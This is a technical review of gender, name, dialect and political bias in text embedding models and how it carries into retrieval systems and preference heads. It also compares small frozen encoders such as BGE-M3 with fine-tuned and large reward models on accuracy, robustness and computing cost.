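The result of a bias test can depend on which words stand for a group. In *Bias in Text Embedding Models*, Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues (2024) tested nine models on nearly 60 occupations, measuring whether each occupation was closer to "woman" or "man" and to "girl" or "boy". Most models placed nurses and homemakers closer to the female words and captains and managers closer to the male ones. But in Cohere's English model, "lawyer" was closer to "man" than to "woman" and closer to "girl" than to "boy". The nine models included a version of BGE-large made for Chinese, which ranked "sheriff" among the most female occupations. Since the test words were English, this result reveals little about BGE-M3.

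The differences also varied in size, from about ±0.02 in Voyage AI's model to between −0.2 and 0.5 in a model trained for web search. Some encoders give nearly all pairs of texts similar scores while others spread them widely, so the larger differences don't mean that the second model is many times more biased.

A larger test from October 2024 suggests that better encoders contain more stereotypes. *On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection* (Uriot, 2024) tested 19 models for associations with gender, age and wealth. The gender test embeds sentences such as "This person's profession is nurse" for 48 occupations and counts how many are closer to the words for the stereotypical gender. If a model had no such associations, about half would be. In the nine most biased models, which include the English BGE-large and multilingual-e5-large-instruct, the share was 94% to 100%. A model's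 rank on MTEB correlated at 0.77 with its bias on this type of test, and at 0.79 with its bias on a second test, which projects texts onto a direction for gender, age or wealth.

Uriot's likely explanation is that a stronger encoder captures more relationships of every kind, including unwelcome ones. Several weak models could barely separate female words from male words, so their low bias scores don't show that they are fair. A low score can also come from a different skew. Four models scored 0.38 on the gender test, which means they matched the stereotype for 18 of 48 occupations. Exactly 18 of the occupations are stereotypically female, so a model that placed every occupation closer to the female words would get this score. The evidence for the trend is limited, because only 13 of the 19 models had an MTEB score and all the text was in English.

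Names affect embeddings even more visibly. In *What is in a name?* (February 2025), Manchanda and Shivaswamy compared three very short stories. In the first, Alejandro gently examines an injured bird and feeds it. The second has the same plot, but the man is called Jelani. In the third, Alejandro tracks the bird and eats it. Thirteen of 14 embedding models, including all three multilingual sentence encoders tested, placed the first story closer to the third than to the second. The researchers also randomly swapped the names of people and countries in film summaries. The average similarity between versions of the same plot ranged from 0.68 to 0.89, depending on the model.

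Sensitivity to names is needed to search for articles about a particular person, and is not in itself a stereotype. But names often indicate gender, ethnicity or religion, so a head can learn to score groups higher or lower based on names.

### Multilingual models and other languages

The problem is harder to avoid in languages with grammatical gender, because a job title may reveal whether the person is a man or a woman. García-Sardiña, Fabregat and colleagues (2025) tested five multilingual embedding models in German, Spanish, French and Portuguese in *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages*. They searched the same list of jobs with the feminine and masculine forms of a title, then compared the two rankings. Their measure averages the overlap between the top results at every depth. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0.5 on average for unrelated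 ones.

The scores ranged from 0.89 to 0.95, close to perfect, but the lists contain thousands of jobs, and small changes near the top matter most to a job seeker. In the worst Spanish case for one of the E5 models, the masculine "abogado" (lawyer) returned two assistant or associate positions in the top 20, while the feminine "abogada" returned eight junior positions, including an internship. Spelling may explain part of the difference, since every job in the list was in the masculine form. The model with the least gender effect, a multilingual MiniLM, was also the least accurate at matching jobs, in line with Uriot's results in English.

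Further training can change a multilingual encoder's measured bias, though the change is hard to interpret. In October 2026, Yadav compared versions of multilingual E5 on 99,000 English biographies from 28 professions, measuring the average similarity between men's and women's biographies in each profession. The average was 0.78 for the original E5-base and 0.60 for a version trained by distillation to reproduce another model's outputs. Training E5-base to separate relevant from irrelevant texts made no significant difference. Yadav reads lower similarity as more bias, but the measure doesn't include the similarity between pairs of men's biographies as a baseline, so an encoder that spreads all texts further apart would score lower even if gender had no more effect on its embeddings. When Yadav adjusted the embeddings for their overall geometry, the difference became unstable and sometimes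 reversed. A second test, which compares stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentence endings, gave some support to the distillation finding, but only in some categories.

Most other multilingual evidence comes from generative models. *EuroGEST* (2025) tested six families of them in 30 European languages and found stronger gender stereotypes in larger models. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the same model could produce stereotypes at different rates in English and Swahili, so an encoder's test results in English may not hold in other languages. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, a survey by Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025), found little research on how to reduce bias in several languages at once. None of the tests described here covers BGE-M3.

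### From the encoder to the user

Bias in an encoder can affect people through retrieval-augmented generation, in which an embedding model finds a document and a language model uses it to help answer a question. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) asked such systems questions for which either a man or a woman could be a correct answer, such as "Who is a famous athlete?" They scored gender bias from −1 (all men) to 1 (all women). The embedding model, GTE-base, scored −0.25, meaning it returned more documents about men than about women. The language model Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.52 without a document and −0.62 with one.

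The researchers then fine-tuned 20 versions of the encoder with different biases and found a roughly linear relationship,

$$R = s\,E + L + \varepsilon$$

where $R$ is the bias of the whole system, $E$ that of the encoder, $L$ that of the language model on its own, and $\varepsilon$ covers other influences. The sensitivity $s$ indicates how much of a change in the encoder passes through to the answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, $R$ rose from −0.62 to 0 as $E$ rose from −0.25 to 0.38, so $s$ was close to 1. For a question about a leader of the civil rights movement, one tuned encoder retrieved a page about Rosa Parks instead of Martin Luther King, and a much larger Llama model changed its answer accordingly. On political questions the sensitivity was lower and varied more between language models. Gemma 2 models, for instance, responded little to the documents.

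The wording of a question can also reveal something about the asker. In September 2026, *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* compared left-leaning and right-leaning questions about the same aspect of the same news story. All five embedding models returned more articles from the asker's own side, but the differences were small. The lean of the top ten results differed by 0.023 to 0.045, on a scale where replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one counts as 0.2. That is about one replaced article in every four to nine questions. Keyword search had a gap of 0.043, so the effect is not specific to embeddings.

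The study also rewrote health questions in African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. Every embedding model ranked the doctor's answer lower for the rewritten questions. The rewriting added some unnatural errors, so these results probably overstate the effect of dialect, but the gap also appeared between real questions. Linear classifiers identified political lean from the query embeddings with an F1 of about 85%, and dialect with an F1 of about 99%. A preference head that receives the prompt along with the response may therefore have information about who wrote the prompt.

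### How a swapped word changes a ranking

The path from an embedding to a preference score is easiest to follow with a linear head. Let $w$ be its weights and $e(A)$ the embedding of response A. Replacing "he" with "she" in the response moves the embedding by some vector $d$, and the new score is

$$w \cdot \big(e(A) + d\big) = w \cdot e(A) + w \cdot d$$

The swap changes the score by $w \cdot d$. If response A originally beat response B by a margin $m$, the new margin is $m + w \cdot d$. The ranking flips when $w \cdot d < -m$.

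In this invented example, both responses describe how an engineer repaired a bridge, and each embedding has only three numbers.

| Response | Clarity | Technical content | Gender (positive for women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with "he" | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| A with "she" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| B with "he" | 0.55 | 0.50 | −0.20 |

The swap should change only the last number, but this encoder associates engineering with men, so the technical number also falls, giving $d = (0, -0.10, 0.40)$. The next table shows how three heads score the same embeddings.

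| Head weights | Change in score, $w \cdot d$ | A's margin over B, before and after the swap | Chance of preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3, 0) | −0.30 | 0.20 → −0.10 | 55% → 48% |
| (2, 3, 0.75) | 0 | 0.20 → 0.20 | 55% → 55% |
| (2, 3, −0.5) | −0.50 | 0.20 → −0.30 | 55% → 43% |

The first head gives gender no weight, but its ranking still changes because it gives technical content a positive weight and the encoder understates that content when the engineer is a woman. The second head has a positive weight on gender that exactly offsets the association. The third adds a direct penalty for women to the encoder's bias. The association in the encoder therefore doesn't determine whether the scores are biased, and showing that a head gives gender no weight doesn't rule out bias.

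If B also contained "she" and moved by the same $d$, both scores would change equally and the ranking would stay the same. A group term in the prompt also moves both embeddings when the encoder processes the prompt together with each response, and the margin then changes by $w \cdot (d_A - d_B)$. A safety classifier instead compares a single score with a fixed threshold, so a shift in that score can be enough to block a text.

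The name-swap experiment allows a rough estimate of how much names could change a score. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, film plots that differed only in names had an average similarity of 0.74, which is a distance of about 0.72 between embeddings of length 1. If the head's weight vector has length 5, swapping the names could change the score by as much as 3.6. If the embedding moved in a random direction in the 1,536-dimensional space, the typical change would be only about 0.09. Real movements aren't random, so the change could be considerably larger, and it has to be measured for each head. If the head is a neural network or a set of decision trees, there is no single $w \cdot d$ to compute, but a developer can embed the swapped text and compare the two scores.

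### How preference data changes the effect

The comparisons used for training determine the direction of $w$. With the Bradley-Terry loss, each comparison adjusts the weights by an amount proportional to

$$(1-p)\,\big(e_{\text{chosen}} - e_{\text{rejected}}\big)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the head gave to the person's actual choice. If annotators more often choose the answer about a man when two answers are otherwise alike, these adjustments add up to a penalty for moving towards women. If men and women appear equally often in the chosen answers, the direct effect tends to cancel, although an indirect one can remain, as with the first head in the example.

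In heavily trained reward models, preference data can suppress one stereotype and leave another. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 reward models on pairs of sentence endings, one stereotypical and one anti-stereotypical. The leading models scored the anti-stereotypical ending higher for race and religion but the stereotypical one higher for gender and profession. These opposing preferences could cancel to nearly zero in the overall average. Across 24 of the models, scores on the RewardBench test correlated positively with how often a model avoided stereotypes for race (0.56) and religion (0.52), but negatively for gender (−0.37).

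One possible reason, which the study doesn't test, is that safety data contains many examples of racist and religious abuse but few of mild assumptions about jobs. The sentence endings may also differ in how natural they sound, which would affect the scores. Since these are trained reward models, the results don't indicate how a head on BGE-M3 would behave. But they show that a developer needs to check each kind of stereotype separately, because opposite errors can cancel out in an average.

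### Recognising a stereotype

The survey *Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing* (Cignarella, Giachanou and Lefever, 2025) defines stereotypes as recurring, socially constructed associations that attribute fixed characteristics to people because of their group. A stereotype needn't be hostile, so a classifier trained on labels for hateful text may miss one such as "Older employees struggle with technology."

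A detector must identify which group a text mentions and what the text claims about it, while a fair preference score should usually stay the same when the group changes. Both can use the same frozen embeddings if they have different heads. If $d$ is the change in the embedding when "younger employees" becomes "older employees" in the sentence about technology, the detector should respond strongly to $d$ and the preference head's response should be near zero. Removing all age information from the encoder would help the preference head, but the detector could no longer distinguish the two sentences.

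Detection is also difficult because a text can mention a group and a trait without endorsing a stereotype. For example, "It is a myth that older employees struggle with technology" rejects the stereotype, but its embedding may be very close to the stereotype's because texts with opposite stances often have high cosine similarity. The detector's training data should therefore include texts that quote or reject stereotypes.

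Finding a stereotype in a model's hidden states doesn't prove that it affects the model's output. In September 2026, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues tested for this effect in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, using three generative models of eight or nine billion parameters in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. In one example, a grandson and grandfather are booking a taxi by phone, and the model has to answer who was uncomfortable with the phone. The text makes clear that the grandson was struggling. Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English, Spanish and Turkish, but in Dutch it answered "grandfather".

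The researchers trained linear classifiers on each layer's hidden states to distinguish texts ending with the correct answer from texts ending with the stereotypical one. Average F1 at the best layer was between 0.85 and 0.90. The best layers were in the middle or later part of the network, but the hidden states had the strongest estimated influence on the output in the final layer, 36% to 53% of the network's depth later. Because the stereotypical answer was always wrong, the classifiers may have partly detected contradictions with the text rather than stereotypes.

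In a further test, the team switched off individual features that responded differently to stereotypical answers. Removing a feature sometimes reduced the measured bias and sometimes increased it, and only 6% to 18% of the features had a similar effect across languages. These findings are about generative models and may not apply to retrieval-trained encoders, even ones built from the same family, such as Qwen3 Embedding. Still, they are a reason to test a preference head by swapping words and comparing scores in each language, rather than relying on a high probe score, which shows only that the information is available.

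### What the remedies gain and lose

Uriot added a sentence stating that the person's gender was unknown. In the nine models with the strongest gender associations, the bias measure fell from 94–100% to 69–94%, still well above the 50% expected without bias. In seven weaker models, every occupation ended up closer to the female words. Uriot attributes this to over-compensation, but the four models that scored 0.38 had probably placed every occupation closer to the female words before Uriot added the sentence, so their results are poor evidence that the sentence had this effect.

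Manchanda and Shivaswamy had a language model delete names from texts before embedding them. The table shows two of their tests. The first measures whether an encoder matches texts with the same meaning rather than texts with the same names, where chance is 0.5. The second measures the rank correlation between similarity scores and human ratings of summaries.

| Model | Matching by meaning | Rating summaries |
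|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.19 → 0.98 | 0.262 → 0.344 |
| paraphrase-multilingual-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 0.21 → 0.99 | 0.261 → 0.332 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.12 → 1.00 | 0.374 → 0.382 |
| Google's Gemini model | 0.71 → 1.00 | 0.381 → 0.390 |
| voyage-3-lite | 0.18 → 1.00 | 0.359 → 0.322 |

The large gains in the first column come from only ten sets of texts that the researchers designed to make names misleading. The gains on summaries are smaller, and Voyage AI's model got worse. Deleting names also removes information that a good answer may need, such as which politician made a statement. It leaves pronouns in place, as well as gendered job titles in Spanish or German. Running a language model on every text would also use up much of the computing time that a frozen encoder saves.

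*Projection.* A developer can remove a direction $g$ of length 1 from every embedding. For a linear head, this is equivalent to changing the weights, so nobody has to edit the stored embeddings:

$$w \cdot \big(e - (e \cdot g)\,g\big) = \big(w - (w \cdot g)\,g\big) \cdot e$$

In the bridge example, removing the gender number does not change the first head, which already does not use it. Removing the direction of $d$ works better. The weights become about (2, 2.82, 0.71), the swap no longer changes the score, and A's original margin falls only from 0.20 to 0.18. But swapping other words shifts the embedding differently. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that gender information is spread over hundreds of directions, so removing one direction leaves much of it behind, and removing many would also remove useful information.

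Kim and colleagues used projection to balance the gender of the answers, which lowered search quality on seven datasets from 0.526 to about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. They strengthened the "female" direction in the queries to counteract the language model's bias. Removing a direction instead might lower search quality less.

Fine-tuning GTE-base to return more documents about women balanced the language model's answers with almost no loss in search quality, which stayed between 0.519 and 0.528. It took less than two hours on one graphics processor. On the political task, search quality fell by as much as 0.045 for one language model. A preference head has no language model whose bias must be counteracted, so it would need a neutral encoder rather than one biased the other way. Fine-tuning also requires re-embedding all stored texts and retraining every head.

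Correcting bias inside the encoder may be difficult. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) traced gender sensitivity to the vectors for individual words and then to a small set of attention units in the later layers. These units also help match query words with document words, so changing them to reduce bias can also affect relevance.

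*Training the head on swapped pairs.* A developer can copy a response, change only the group term, and add the pair to the training data twice, with each version preferred once. The average loss for the pair is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\big(1+e^{-w \cdot d}\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\big(1+e^{w \cdot d}\big)$$

This is smallest when $w \cdot d = 0$, so the added pairs push the head towards giving both versions the same score. The encoder stays frozen, so only the new texts need embedding. None of the studies above tests this on frozen embeddings. The ordinary comparisons may pull the weights back towards a stereotype, so the developer would have to choose how heavily to count the swapped pairs. The method covers only the terms and languages in those pairs. A Spanish swap has to change articles and adjectives as well as the noun, and some texts, such as advice about pregnancy, should not get the same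 score after a swap.

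## Frozen small encoders compared with fine-tuned and larger models

A developer who needs a preference model has four main options. The cheapest is a head on a small frozen encoder such as BGE-M3. The others are fine-tuning a small encoder, training a head on a large frozen model, and using a large model as an end-to-end reward model or a prompted judge. None of the studies below tests all four on the same preference data, so comparing them requires combining results from separate studies.

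### Small encoders fine-tuned on preferences

In *Tiny Reward Models* (July 2025), Sarah Pan fine-tuned ModernBERT, an open encoder with 150 or 400 million parameters, and named the results TinyRM. Pan tried three training formats:

1. A pooling step reduces the hidden states to one vector, and a head classifies it.
2. The encoder labels every token according to whether it comes from the chosen or the rejected response.
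3. The encoder reads an instruction and both responses, then fills in the missing number at the end of the sentence "The better option is choice".

The third format did much better than the others, though Pan gives no figures for the first two. The pooled format is the closest to a head on BGE-M3, and it did worse even with fine-tuning. The table shows pairwise accuracy on RewardBench.

| Model | Parameters | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
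|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyRM, one model per domain | 400 million | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| TinyRM, one model per domain | 150 million | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| TinyRM, one model for everything | 400 million | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward model | 400 million | 82.8 | 38.5 | 73.4 | 64.9 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM | 70 billion | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

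The larger TinyRM models match the 70-billion-parameter model on reasoning and come close on safety, but trail it by 11 points on chat. Training first on ordinary conversations raised the chat score to 83.9%.

The comparison favours TinyRM because it was given both responses at once, while the official RewardBench procedure scores each response alone. Pan acknowledges this. The best results also require a separate model for each domain, so a developer has to know each prompt's domain in advance.

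TinyRM's 91.2% reasoning score could also partly reflect a formatting pattern in RewardBench. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *reWordBench* that in the benchmark's mathematics pairs, the correct response always puts its final answer in a box and the wrong one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. When they swapped the two formats, one leading reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%.

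The Skywork-Reward-V2 family gives a fairer measure of the effect of model size because its models score each response alone. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces their results on RM-Bench, which pairs correct responses with subtly wrong ones. The longer or more elaborately formatted response is the correct one in easy pairs and the wrong one in hard pairs.

| Skywork-Reward-V2 model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
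|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 93.0 | 83.4 | 59.7 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 92.1 | 84.7 | 67.9 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.6 |

The smallest model, about the size of BGE-M3, trails the largest by less than 2 points on easy pairs and by 15 on hard ones, so the extra parameters mainly help when style favors the worse response. Training can matter more than size, since an older Skywork model with eight billion parameters averaged only 64.7%, compared with 74.4% for the smallest model. All of these are generative models fine-tuned end to end, so the smallest model's score should not be used to estimate the accuracy of a frozen BGE-M3.

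### Where the leading models stand

The best models now score above 95% on RewardBench, which leaves little room to tell them apart. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six domains, the model must pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. One of these domains, "Focus", tests whether the model can spot off-topic responses. The sixth, "Ties", uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks that the model ranks all of them above the wrong ones without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

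| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Precise instructions | Factuality | Ties | Focus | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B as judge, with rubrics and checks | 85.1 | 88.1 | 71.0 | 79.5 | 97.3 | 82.7 | 92.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 84.1 | 77.6 | 66.3 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 98.4 | 96.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B as judge | 80.0 | 84.4 | 61.8 | 76.8 | 88.6 | 77.7 | 90.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 78.4 | 77.0 | 50.0 | 79.9 | 72.9 | 96.4 | 94.0 |
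| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3B | 74.7 | 69.4 | 45.6 | 76.2 | 67.7 | 96.0 | 93.1 |

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the top result. For each prompt, a language model writes a rubric (a weighted list of criteria) and short programs that check requirements such as a word limit. A judge then marks each criterion as met, partly met or unmet, and separately grades the whole response. The reward is the average of the rubric score, the grade and the share of checks passed. *Skill-RM* (2026), another judging method, reached 85.0 with the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5.

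The best trained reward model scores only a point below the best judges, but their strengths differ. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a judge with learned rubrics scored 81.9 on precise instructions and 72.4 on safety, while the Skywork reward model scored 64.1 and 96.7.

A head on a large frozen model does less well. *Diffusion Reward Models* keeps the encoder of an older eight-billion-parameter reward model, FsfairX, and replaces its head with one that generates a range of possible scores. This version scored 65.6 on RewardBench 2, up from 62.9 with the original head. ArmoRM, which has a simpler head on the same base and uses the same training data, scored 66.5. The much more elaborate head therefore did no better than ArmoRM's on this benchmark, though it did better on some others. The 18-point gap to Skywork's Llama model also reflects newer and larger training data, so it doesn't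 measure the effect of freezing alone.

Neither these published tables nor the multilingual results include a head on a retrieval-trained embedding. M-RewardBench translates RewardBench's chat, safety and reasoning examples into 23 languages and adds a translation task. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark covering ten cultures.

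*mR3* (2025) reports that its 14-billion-parameter judge, which reasons before giving a verdict, averaged 85.0% across benchmarks including M-RewardBench. That is 4.2 points above NVIDIA's 49-billion-parameter multilingual model and 0.9 above GPT-OSS-120B, the model it learned from. Similar judges trained only on English led on the English RewardBench but fell behind in other languages. A multilingual encoder could have the same weakness if all its preference labels are in English.

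### Errors that more labels can and cannot repair

More comparisons help when the embedding already contains what people care about but the head has not yet learned how to weight it. Likely examples are tone, refusals, level of detail and stance, which a linear projection recovered from frozen vectors using votes on the topic. More comparisons help much less when the encoder did not compute the information that determines people's preferences.

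In one of reWordBench's arithmetic examples, the correct response finds an angle of 76° and the wrong one gives 90°. An embedding may record both numbers, but the head can't identify the correct one unless the encoder has in effect done the calculation. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on several combinations of base model and preference data, and found that the base model mattered far more than the data in mathematics. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B beat ones built on Llama models ten times the size. Preference data made a clearer difference in other areas. One dataset helped on safety and focus, and another helped on factuality.

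An embedding can contain factual details that are still hard to use. In the planning tests by Shlomi and colleagues, an action changes a few facts in a long description, and BGE-M3's embeddings of the description before and after the action had a cosine similarity of 0.997 to 0.999. Listing the same facts in a different order moved the embedding 1.13 times as far as the action did. At a similarity of 0.998, two embeddings of length 1 are 0.063 apart, so a linear head needs a weight vector of length 16 or more to score them one point apart. Reordering the facts could then change the score by just as much.

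The head learned to use these small differences on familiar problems but performed poorly on new ones. The table shows how often it ranked the correct next situation in the top five of 128 candidates, where chance is 3.9%.

| Frozen encoder | Problems seen in training | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| MPNet (110 million parameters) | 70.0 | 26.8 |
| BGE-M3 (568 million) | 99.6 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.5 | 47.7 |
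| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.7 | 54.6 |

Larger encoders did better than BGE-M3 on new problems, but none came close to BGE-M3's score on familiar ones. On three of the nine domains, the same head scored 79.4% with counts of short letter sequences, 56.8% with Llama-3.3-70B and 54.9% with BGE-M3. The descriptions follow a fixed template, which favours counting, so the result wouldn't carry over to ordinary prose, but it shows that the head could learn the task from a representation that kept the details distinct. In a harder version of the test, where the candidates were all the situations in a domain, fine-tuning BGE-M3 with LoRA raised first-place accuracy on new problems from 3.8% to 9.3%.

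Even large reward models have trouble judging whether a response follows a precise instruction, such as to answer without the letter "u". A short program can check this perfectly, but an encoder that reads whole words or word pieces may not record which letters they contain. For constraints like this, adding a program to the head is better than collecting more comparisons.

Retraining the head on half of the labels and then on all of them can help identify what limits accuracy. If accuracy is still rising, more labels should help. If several kinds of head level off at the same accuracy, the limit is probably the encoder or the quality of the labels. *RAGCompass* (2026) gives an example from a different task, choosing which search system should handle a query. About twenty head designs on a frozen model scored between 0.344 and 0.353, all slightly below the 0.360 to 0.362 reached by training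 the model and head together.

Noisy labels set a ceiling of their own. *Diffusion Reward Models* cites an agreement rate of about 63% between annotators on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. If a share $q$ of annotators prefers the more popular response in a pair, two of them agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

This equals 0.63 when $q$ is about 0.755. Even a perfect model of popular taste would then predict a single annotator's choice at most 75.5% of the time, and allowing $q$ to vary between pairs can only lower that limit.

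### Adding explicit features

A hybrid reward model gives the head simple measurements alongside the embedding. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, fine-tuned ten models with LoRA on HH-RLHF and added four features: the response's length, its toxicity, whether it is a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt. With $h$ for the embedding and $f$ for the features, the reward is

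$$r = w \cdot h + \phi \cdot f + \psi \cdot (h \odot f)$$

The last term represents interactions, so the effect of length, for example, can depend on the content. The table shows pairwise accuracy for four of the models. BGE-large and E5-large are trained for retrieval.

| Model | Text only | With features |
|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 63 | 70 |
| E5-large | 67 | 75 |
| Starling-RM-7B | 70 | 79 |
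| OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward model | 72 | 83 |

For the DeBERTa model, toxicity was the most useful single feature, raising accuracy from 72% to 78%. Similarity raised it to 77%, length to 75% and refusals to 74%.

These gains look too large. An accuracy of 83% is well above the 75.5% ceiling implied by the annotators' agreement rate. Length alone added 3 points, even though the chosen responses averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones only slightly fewer, at 940. Another team should reproduce the results before anyone relies on the size of the gains.

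The method still takes little computation to try with a frozen encoder. Length takes almost none to measure, a second head on the same vectors could estimate toxicity, and the similarity between prompt and response can be calculated directly from their embeddings if they are embedded separately.

### Reworded inputs and shortcuts

A good reward model should rank two responses the same way after a change that doesn't affect their quality. Wu and colleagues applied 28 such changes to RewardBench, including paraphrases, typing errors and extra quotation marks. Leading reward models lost accuracy, in many cases falling below chance. The researchers then trained a model with a penalty for giving a text and its paraphrase different scores.

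| RewardBench category | Standard training, original → changed text | With the paraphrase penalty, original → changed text |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

The penalty reduced the drop in every category, including for kinds of changes the model hadn't seen in training, but it lowered accuracy on the original texts by 2 to 6 points. On safety, the penalised model did worse on both the original and the changed texts, so its smaller drop isn't an improvement.

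For a linear head on frozen vectors, the penalty for a response $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde{y}$ would be

$$\lambda\,\big(w \cdot (e(y) - e(\tilde{y}))\big)^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength. Each paraphrase needs embedding only once. Contrastive training already places many paraphrases close together, which may help, but the study tested no retrieval-trained encoders.

A shortcut is a feature that goes along with people's choices in the training data without being what they want. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, discuss length, an agreeable tone and sycophancy. If the chosen responses in the training data mostly agree with the user, a reward model can learn to reward agreement, and then fail on prompts where the user is wrong. Part of their remedy adds the squared correlation between the reward and each shortcut feature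 $f_j$ to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{R} = \sum_j \operatorname{corr}(r, f_j)^2$$

This penalty is easy to compute for a head on stored vectors, but a strong one would hide cases where a longer answer is better because it contains more of what the user asked for. A milder option is to give the head the answer's length as a separate input during training and hold that input constant when scoring, though none of these studies tests this on frozen embeddings. With either method, the developer should check accuracy on pairs where the worse response is longer, as in RM-Bench's hard pairs.

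### The cost of scoring a million responses

A transformer does about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. This count should cover only the transformer layers. BGE-M3 has 568 million parameters, but 256 million of them form a table that supplies a starting vector for each token, and looking up a row takes no multiplication. Each of its 24 layers has about $12 \times 1{,}024^2$ parameters, which gives

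$$24 \times 12 \times 1{,}024^2 \approx 302 \text{ million}$$

Comparing each token with the others in the text adds some computation. The next table applies the same count to Llama-3.1-8B, the base of the best Skywork model, for a million texts of 1,000 tokens each, including the prompt. The estimates are for a graphics processor that sustains 100 trillion operations per second.

| | BGE-M3 | Llama-3.1-8B |
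|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the layers | 0.30 billion | 6.98 billion |
| Operations per token in the layers | 0.60 billion | 13.96 billion |
| Operations per token to compare tokens | 0.10 billion | 0.26 billion |
| Operations for a million responses | 7.0 × 10¹⁷ | 1.42 × 10¹⁹ |
| Time | 1.95 hours | 39.5 hours |

The larger model takes about 20 times as much computation, although it has only 14 times as many parameters in total. BGE-M3 would need about 16 days on an ordinary processor that performs half a trillion operations per second. A neural-network head with 328,449 parameters could score all million vectors on the same processor in a second or two, so only the head is practical to run there at this scale.

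A judge with a rubric can require more computation than either. Qwen3.5-35B uses about three billion parameters for each token. Running it on a response eleven times, once for each of ten criteria and once for an overall grade, takes nearly five times as much computation as one pass through the eight-billion-parameter model, unless the software reuses computation from earlier passes.

Storing a response's vector saves computation only when new heads have to score the same response again. When a chatbot is in use or in training, each response usually needs only one score, because every response is new. The table gives the hours of processor time for the same million responses, excluding training and the negligible time used by the heads.

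| Option | 1 round of scoring | 10 rounds | 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small frozen encoder, stored vectors | 1.95 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Small encoder, fine-tuned again each round | 1.95 | 19.5 | 97.5 |
| Large frozen encoder, stored vectors | 39.5 | 39.5 | 39.5 |
| Large reward model, fine-tuned again each round | 39.5 | 395 | 1,975 |

After about 20 rounds, a large frozen encoder becomes cheaper than a small one that is fine-tuned every round. Someone who expects to train hundreds of heads on a fixed collection may therefore do best with a large frozen model. Its stored vectors would take up 16 gigabytes, compared with 4 for BGE-M3.

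### When the encoder changes

A head works only with the encoder that produced its training vectors. Suppose a text has the embedding (1, 0) and the head's weights are (2, 0), so its score is 2. A new version of the encoder might rotate every embedding by 90 degrees. Cosine similarities would stay the same, so a search engine that re-embedded its documents would work as before. But the text's embedding would now be (0, 1), and its score would be 0.

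A developer can avoid this problem indefinitely by keeping a copy of an open model such as BGE-M3, but closed services don't allow that. Of the five embedding models in *Test-Time Optimization of Query Embeddings with Ranking Aware Reward Maximization* (2026), three have downloadable weights, while Gemini Embedding 1 and 2 run only on Google's servers. If a provider withdraws a model, the old head can still score the old vectors, but the developer can't produce compatible vectors for new texts. The developer then has to embed the whole collection again, a billion tokens in the example above, and retrain every head.

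Keeping the original texts and comparisons is therefore as important as keeping the vectors. A developer who has the texts could also embed a sample of them with the new model and fit a matrix that converts new vectors into old ones, although the conversion would add errors. A provider might also change a model without announcing it. A developer could detect this by embedding a fixed set of texts every week and comparing the results with saved vectors.

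Large reward models need upkeep too. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same chatbot by reinforcement learning. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 gave similar results if they came from the same model family as the chatbot and had trained on similar prompts. Without this match, results fell sharply, even for high-scoring reward models. The researchers therefore recommend repeating a good reward model's training recipe on one's own base model instead of downloading the finished model.

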